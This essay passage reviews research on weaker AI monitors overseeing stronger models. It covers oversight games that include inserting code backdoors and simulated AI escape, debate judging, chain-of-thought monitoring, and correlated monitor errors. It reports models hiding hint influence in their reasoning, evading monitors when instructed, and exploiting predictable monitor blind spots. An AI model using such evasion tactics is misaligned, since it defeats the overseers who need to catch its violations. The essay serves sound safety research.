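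Some monitored systems are not opponents. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model an AI agent that chooses between acting alone and asking the human, while the human chooses between trusting and overseeing. The human can step in only if the agent asks. They prove that, under conditions that tie the two sides' interests together, the human doesn't lose when the agent gains by acting more independently. Both sides then benefit from being predictable, as in the Battle of the Sexes. Random inspection is meant for systems whose interests the developer can't vouch for.

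### Guards and Houdinis

Measuring how much *d* falls when the monitored system is somewhat more capable requires experiments. Engels and colleagues tested models on Counting-to-21 and also had them play four games about oversight. In these games, a model called Houdini tries to get away with something, and a model called the Guard tries to stop it.

- **Mafia.** One player is secretly the Mafia and five are villagers. The Mafia eliminates a villager each night, and each day the survivors discuss whom they suspect and vote someone out. The villagers are the Guards.
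- **Debate.** Two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge picks a winner. The judge is the Guard.
- **Backdoor Code.** Houdini alters a working program so that it still passes the usual tests but gives a wrong answer to one particular input. The Guard reads the program and says whether it hides anything.
- **Wargames.** Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from the company that built it, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the AI escaped.

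Each model got separate ratings as Guard and Houdini in each game. As they had for Counting-to-21, Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general ability by fitting a line with two flat ends, or a simpler line where the data showed no flat end.

| Game | Houdini's skill as ability rises | Guard's skill as ability rises | Estimated success of oversight across a 400-point gap |
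|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Rises slightly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

In three of the four games, extra ability helped the Guard more than Houdini. The exception was Backdoor Code, where more capable models produced working backdoors more often. Those backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard than the working backdoors of weaker models, so the advantage came from programming skill. Someone looking only at wins and losses could easily have mistaken it for skill at deception.

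The percentages in the last column are extrapolations. The strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart, so Engels and colleagues calculated the rates by extending the fitted lines. They also assumed *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Each percentage is for the number of steps that works best. The figure for debate is no more reassuring than the others, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

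Nested oversight divides a large gap in ability into smaller steps, but this doesn't always make the gap manageable, because every step has to succeed. Suppose each point of ability adds one point of skill on both sides, and the game is even between equals. Under the Elo formula, a Guard facing a Houdini 400 points stronger succeeds 9% of the time. Dividing the gap into two steps of 200 points lowers this to 6%, because each step succeeds only 24% of the time and both must succeed. Dividing the gap helps if the rules give the Guard a head start worth 400 points at each step. A single step then succeeds 50% of the time, and two steps succeed 58% of the time.

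Between near-peers, too, the design of the game can matter more than a modest gap in ability. A Guard 100 points weaker than its opponent wins 36% of games when the rules favor neither side, but 64% when they give it a 200-point advantage.

Engels and colleagues ran these experiments in early 2025, and their strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which current models far surpass. They also told the models to misbehave, and role-playing an escape is quite different from attempting one. Nobody seems to have repeated all four games with current models, but two groups have retested debate.

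### Does debate help a weaker judge?

The idea behind debate is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone may recognise it when a stronger model points it out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a second copy acted as critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also decided after hearing only the proposer's defence of its own answer.

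The table shows how many problems each model solved by itself and how much the critic improved the judge's score. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | 1.4 |
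| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | 15.7 |

In the first two rows, the stronger model solved about nine percentage points more problems than its judge, yet the critic helped a good deal in one case and hardly at all in the other. The size of the gap therefore doesn't predict whether debate works. Elasky and colleagues found that it worked when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. In the two failures, neither was true. (With only five pairs of models, this is a promising hypothesis and not much more.)

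When debate did help, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Debate therefore seems to work more as a second check on the answer than as a contest between the debaters.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides on little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Hearing a single expert argue for one answer did not help them.

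Debate had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models started with much higher scores than the human judges, so they had less room to improve. Carro and colleagues had chosen questions on which about half of the human judges would begin with a false belief.

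### Reading a stronger model's mind, more or less

The leading models reason in writing before they act, and researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. A monitor that can read it has an information advantage like the one Allied codebreakers had. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that reading o3-mini's chain of thought let GPT-4o effectively monitor it for cheating on coding tasks, even though o3-mini was the stronger model.

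Guan and colleagues (2025) built a larger set of tests. In one type, the researchers add a hint to a task, and the monitor has to detect whether the hint changed the model's answer. In another, the monitor has to identify which steps the model took to solve a problem. In a third, it has to detect whether the model's output has some property, such as cheating. The researchers found that monitors do much better with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone, and that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

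OpenAI has since run these tests on Astra, using an older and weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor. Astra's reasoning was less useful to Sol than the reasoning of another copy of Sol. Astra tended to write less, sometimes nothing, and left out evidence the monitor needed. The difference mostly disappeared when Astra reasoned at length, but not always. In one set of health questions, a hint shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them as if it had reached them without the hint.

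This seems to be due more to what Astra wrote than to the gap in ability. Even a more intelligent monitor can't read what the other model doesn't write down. Similarity between the models may also have mattered, since Sol was reading a copy of itself in one case and a different model in the other.

Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often disclosed that a hint had influenced them, and partly because Astra was worse at hiding what it had done in one test. But when instructed to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded, and did so more often than Sol.

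Davies and Bearman list five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work:

1. The model has to reason in writing, and need to do so for difficult tasks.
2. People have to be able to read the writing.
3. It has to reflect how the model really reached its answer.
4. The monitor has to catch harmful behaviour when it reads about it.
5. Reading the reasoning has to add something to watching the model's actions.

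Only the fourth depends mainly on how capable the monitor is. The rest depend largely on the monitored model, and they may be getting harder to meet. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remains legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) also summarises a finding by Baker's group that training a model against a monitor produces reasoning that evades the monitor.

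Even a model that has to reason in writing may leave out what a monitor needs to see. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports such failures, though only for harmless behaviour and models with at most 31 billion parameters.

Giving a monitor more information does not guarantee better detection either. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a monitor both a model's reasoning about security flaws and the correct answer. The monitor did no better than always giving the most common verdict would have. A monitor can also detect an effect without anyone understanding what produced it. In the paper's other experiment, a monitor correctly identified when a hint had changed a model's answer, although seven analyses of the model's inner workings failed to isolate a compact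 mechanism for the change.

Sometimes a monitor mainly needs better instructions. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), monitors had to decide whether to block an action, and a 20-line program achieved the best possible result by making one simple comparison. Nine language models fell short of it by between 30 and 49 percentage points, and the more capable ones did no better in any detectable way. Several of the most advanced were among the worst, because they gave the same verdict whatever the evidence. Once the instructions told the models what to compare, their scores rose to nearly 100%. (Nine models are too few to rule out a modest benefit from ability.)

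### Monitors with the same blind spots

A monitor may also miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. To measure this, researchers need to allow for the fact that two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. A standard measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5.

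Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was. They applied it to 130 language models and found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

They also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. For instance, one version of Qwen2.5 marked 71% of a smaller Qwen2.5 model's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51%.

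*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and also found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Buying a monitor from another company may not help much, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

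Adding more monitors helps less than one would hope. If the errors of *n* forecasters are equally large, and every pair has a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By this formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters, would be worth about 2.1. Similarly, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges from seven model families did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

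Discussion doesn't necessarily correct such a panel's errors. When Carro and colleagues let similar AI judges deliberate, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in panels of more varied judges.

This complicates the evidence that models predict similar models well. A monitor that resembles its target may predict the target's behavior well but be bad at noticing what is wrong with it. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers supplied by weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more when the two had initially made different mistakes. The weaker models' answers evidently contained information that the stronger models lacked. A monitor from an unrelated model family might therefore catch more problems than one from the target's own family, even if it is somewhat less capable, although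 this experiment tested training and not monitoring.

### Are small gaps safe?

One argument that slightly weaker monitors are good enough is that a developer runs many copies of the same model, so catching one copy reveals something about all of them. If the copies commit 100 violations and the monitor has a 5% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. On this view, even a much weaker monitor would be good enough.

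But the calculation assumes that the misses are independent. If the monitor misses a violation because of a blind spot, it will miss the other 99 for the same reason, and the chance of catching any of them could stay close to 5%. A more capable monitor wouldn't necessarily fix this, because capable models make similar mistakes. Checks that fail in different ways would help more, such as reading both the actions and the reasoning, or having people look at a random sample.

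A weaker monitor also seems able to deter violations, but an overseer that relies on the monitor's average detection rate may inspect too little. In the example with *g* = 1 and *L* = 9, an overseer that inspects everything needs a detection rate of only 10%, and a monitor one generation behind its target will usually do better than that. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of violations in half of the tasks and 10% in the other half. Its average is 50%, which suggests that inspecting 20% of the work is enough. But a system that can tell the two kinds of task apart will misbehave only in the second kind, where the overseer has to inspect every task to deter it.

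Prediction does matter here, because the system has to forecast where the monitor will fail. A more capable system might do this better, and a small advantage could be enough if the weak spots are easy to find. The overseer can respond by finding them first. If it can tell the two kinds of task apart, it can inspect 11% of the first kind and all of the second, so that the system doesn't gain from violations in either. The overseer has an advantage in this search because it can test its own monitor in private as often as it likes, while the system may get few attempts before it is caught. That advantage shrinks if the system has learned about similar monitors in training.

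The argument against relying on a small gap in ability is strongest where a single violation could do irreversible harm. A monitor that catches 99% of violations still misses ten in a thousand, and what the developer learns about the model from the other 990 comes too late. Deterrence is also least dependable in these cases, because the system may have the most to gain. A developer can require approval before the most dangerous actions, though this slows the work. For ordinary misconduct that the developer can undo, a small gap in ability is probably less worrying than a blind spot or missing information.

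Results from real use are hard to interpret because developers see what the monitor flags but don't know how many violations it misses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI interprets this as better behaviour, which its other tests also suggest. But if both models misbehaved equally often, a monitor that caught 80% of Sol's violations and 40% of Astra's would also raise half as many flags for Astra. A developer can estimate how many violations the monitor catches by telling each model to commit a known number and counting the flags, though these violations may be easier or harder to detect than spontaneous ones.
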